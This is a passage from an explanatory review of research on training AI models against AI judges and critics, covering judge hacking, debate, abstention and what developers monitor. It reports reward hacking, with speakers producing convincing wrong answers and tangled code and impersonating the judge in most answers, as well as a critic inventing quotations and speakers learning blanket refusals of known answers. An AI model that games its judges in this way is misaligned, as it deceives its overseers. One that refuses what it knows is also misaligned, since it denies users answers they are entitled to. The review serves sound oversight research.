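The answers and programs were hardly more likely to be correct than before. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

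The programming model's code also became harder to follow, although training had not rewarded that. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied on a few simple tests of their own. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

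The judges used local checks, as a judge should when it cannot follow an argument. The checks failed because they resembled the ones used in training. A manager who always asks for the same three laboratory certificates would have the same problem.

### Whether a better judge is enough

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small AI model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

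If a is the speaker's accuracy, f the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × r.

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − a. A speaker that is right 90% of the time can look at most 10 percentage points better than it is, while one that is right 20% of the time can look up to 80 points better. Judge hacking can therefore do the most damage on questions the speaker usually gets wrong.

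The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training. A larger model accepted 77% of them. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still let through 55% in one run and 65% on average over three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the panel's false-acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%.

Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the speaker's cut false acceptances to 1.2%, whereas telling it to recompute the answer had left them at 71.9%. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself. On programming problems, a weaker judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did slightly worse when it committed to an answer first. The method therefore offers little help with an argument the judge cannot follow, unless the judge can reach the conclusion another way, such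 as through a separate flood calculation.

Wang (2026) asked in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* whether the speed and extent of judge hacking depend on the judge's ability or on the gap between judge and speaker. Wang trained two small speaker models on school mathematics against a range of judges, in 12 combinations. The table shows results for the smaller speaker, which started with 33% accuracy. The second column gives the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random right answer above a random wrong one.

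| Judge | Ranks right above wrong | Answers accepted, before → after | Speaker's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76% | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 83% | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
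| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones were fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. Even the best judge did not make the speaker more accurate. The judge may not be the reason, since rewarding this speaker for true answers brought no detectable gain either. The larger speaker improved by about five points when Wang rewarded true answers, but not when a judge supplied the reward.

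It is less clear whether the speed of hacking depends on the judge's ability or on the gap between judge and speaker. In one comparison that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its speaker was hacked 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations, and the only judge smaller than its speaker could solve the problems about as well as the speaker could. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening a judge made hacking faster, but this both lowers the judge's ability and widens the gap, so it fits both explanations.

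The best judge accepted one wrong answer that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41. Every step is easy to read, so a penalty for opacity would not have lowered the answer's score. A judge who penalises opacity still has to check clear answers for mistakes.

### Training a critic alongside the speaker

A critic could have pointed out that the sum should be 41. Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic that also learns from the judge's verdicts can prevent judge hacking. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both speaker and critic, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The critic was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the speaker didn't get.

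| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more than the two-point gain when a developer has no answer key to show when to stop training. Training with a critic took longer to reach that accuracy, partly because only half of each batch trained the speaker.

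Without a critic, the speaker learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the impersonation did not become common, though the speaker still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

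The critic did not become honest. It helped the judge by pointing out skipped steps, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues tried instructing it to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to attack almost everything because it was rewarded only for successful attacks. They accept this in principle. After training, they keep only the speaker's first answer, so the critic's job is to improve that answer, and it can argue for one side regardless of the truth, as a lawyer does.

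#### Word limits and rebuttals

In early runs without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer comments and won almost every time. The judge evidently tended to believe longer objections, and the speaker's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but accuracy remained stable.

The limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle error. An engineer could tell the manager in 150 words that a table omits the largest flood, but would struggle to explain why a statistical method underestimates rare floods. Kenton and colleagues regard less restrictive rules as an open problem. The manager could keep the limit for the first objection and allow more space only for an explanation that another engineer can check.

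The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. This judge gained from a second exchange, whereas the normal judge had gained nothing from rebuttals. When the speaker could give a rebuttal, its accuracy came close to what it had been with the normal judge and a single criticism. But the arguments made to the weakened judge were worse. The critic invented quotations, and the speaker made accusations in capital letters.

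The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. An honest expert may also know the right answer but struggle to persuade a judge of it.

### Rejecting when in doubt

Harsh objections are especially effective against a judge that rejects whenever it is unsure. Rejecting when unsure can still look like a good rule when tested on speakers who have not adapted to it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that ten AI judges rejected wrong answers 25% more often when told to decide conservatively than when given the speaker's explanation without that instruction. The effect ranged from a rise of 22.7 percentage points for one judge to a fall of one point for another.

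In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a speaker and a critic on competition mathematics, work that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The critic learned to condemn solutions in strong language whether or not it had found an error. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final speech, when the speaker could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, but the speaker's answers kept improving.

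These results are compatible because training depends on differences between scores. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers score four times as high on average, so training favours them. The judge's verdicts are still poor, since it rejects 80% of the right answers. If the critic became so effective that the judge rejected everything, right and wrong answers would both score 0 and the speaker would have nothing to learn from.

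That may explain why accuracy rose for Wells and colleagues but collapsed in the early runs without word limits. Kenton and colleagues explain the contrast between the two projects differently. The speaker in the other experiment could already solve most of its easier problems, so its developers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. No one has directly tested either explanation, and Wells and colleagues' finding comes from a small set of runs.

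A developer who wants only better answers may therefore tolerate many false rejections during training, as long as right answers keep scoring higher than wrong ones. The manager cannot use the same verdicts to decide whether to raise the water level, and would also lose honest engineers who gave up after repeated rejections.

#### Speakers that can decline to answer

An AI speaker can decline to answer too, if the rules allow it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Even a speaker that is certain of the answer therefore gets more reward on average by declining if the judge accepts such answers less than half the time.

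The researchers made their judges strict because lenient ones taught the speakers to answer every question. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its threshold was above 98%, so it rejected the answer. Of the 750 training questions, the speaker correctly answered 12 about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the speaker refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of other former states that it had known, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries.

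When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the speaker gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it could still produce most of those answers. The researchers also used a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key, and changed only its verdicts on the 12 training answers. Accepting all 12 led the speaker to refuse 5% of the questions about capitals, and rejecting all 12 led it to refuse 90%.

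Neither overall accuracy nor the overall rate of "I don't know" revealed the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it either, because the judges doubted the same kind of answer. Under an opacity penalty, a few false rejections on one difficult subject could therefore teach a speaker to avoid the whole subject, including the parts it could explain clearly. The experiment used short answers, so whether the same happens with long arguments is still unknown.

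Yue and Vance found a way to teach abstention without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained speaker. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer; otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average this worked almost as well as training with an answer key, and the speakers abstained on only about one in ten of the capitals they knew. Choosing the cut-off still required some questions with known answers, and 20 was too low for one speaker on one set of questions.

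### Whether the critic needs training

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied best-of-N selection, a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model writes N answers to a question and submits the one the judge scores highest. Raising N selects more strongly for whatever the judge scores highly, without changing the model. The group used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as speaker and critic, weaker models as judges, and 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean.

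Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on programming but raised it by 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped, but choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary one. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn was no better than having none, and they concluded that speaker and critic have to train together. The difference may lie in what each method lets a speaker learn. Best-of-N selection picks among answers the model already gives, one question at a time, so it cannot build up a general habit such as impersonating the judge, which developed over many training steps. An ordinary critic may be enough until the speaker develops a habit that this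 critic does not expose.

That would make a trained critic more valuable in longer training, but the evidence is inconclusive. Arcadia Alignment also says its questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the speaker too low, to reveal a benefit. With only 28 questions, the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages. They mainly used models with one billion parameters but also tried three and eight billion.

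Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In one debate, the estimator put almost every probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou rightly say that this does not refute the theory, which describes what happens when both sides play well. These models never learned to play. The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn, and say it is not merely a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot establish that, because small models, shallow debates and unreliable rewards could all have produced the same result. Training the eight-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four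 days, so larger tests will be expensive. No training experiment yet supports the method's guarantees against obfuscation.

### What to monitor

A developer who trains a speaker against a judge needs measurements that do not depend on that judge. The most important measurement is accuracy on a hidden set of questions with known answers, which neither the judge nor the training process uses. Zhou's answer key showed in this way that the judge's rising approval was misleading. The hidden questions need to resemble the real tasks, including the difficult ones.

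| What to measure | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hidden set | It falls or stays flat while the reward rises | The speaker is hacking the judge |
| False acceptances | The judge approves more of the hidden set's wrong answers | Errors are becoming more convincing |
| False rejections | The judge rejects more of its right answers | The critic is winning with empty objections |
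| Length | The critic writes more, or the judge's assessments shrink | The judge is reacting to volume or has stopped checking |
| Rate of opaque answers | An independent reader can follow fewer of them | The speaker is hiding errors or no longer explaining |
| Refusals by subject | One subject disappears from the answers | False rejections have taught the speaker to avoid it |

Counting the two kinds of error together can hide a large change. Suppose speakers give 100 right and 100 wrong answers on the hidden set. At first the judge accepts 20 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones. After a critic joins, it accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 35 right ones. The judge is correct 80% of the time in both cases, but honest speakers now fail almost twice as often.

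Someone other than the training judge should count opaque answers, because the speaker may have learned to make that judge feel that it understands. A reader whose judgments don't affect the speaker's reward can do this by trying to find a planted error or explain the argument. Using the same questions each time prevents a change in difficulty from being mistaken for a change in the speaker. Length should be reported separately for the speaker, the critic and the judge, because the average over the whole debate could stay constant while the critic wrote more and the judge less.

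Small hidden sets can miss slow declines. If accuracy is near 75% and each measurement uses a fresh sample of 500 questions, two measurements can differ by about five points by chance. Detecting a difference as small as the two points Kenton and colleagues gained would take more than 3,000 questions per measurement. Using the same questions each time usually makes the comparison more precise.

If accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the developer should return to an earlier saved version and change the judge or the rule before continuing. Choosing the version with the best score on the hidden questions favours versions that were lucky on them, so the developer needs a second hidden set, used only once, to measure the final speaker.
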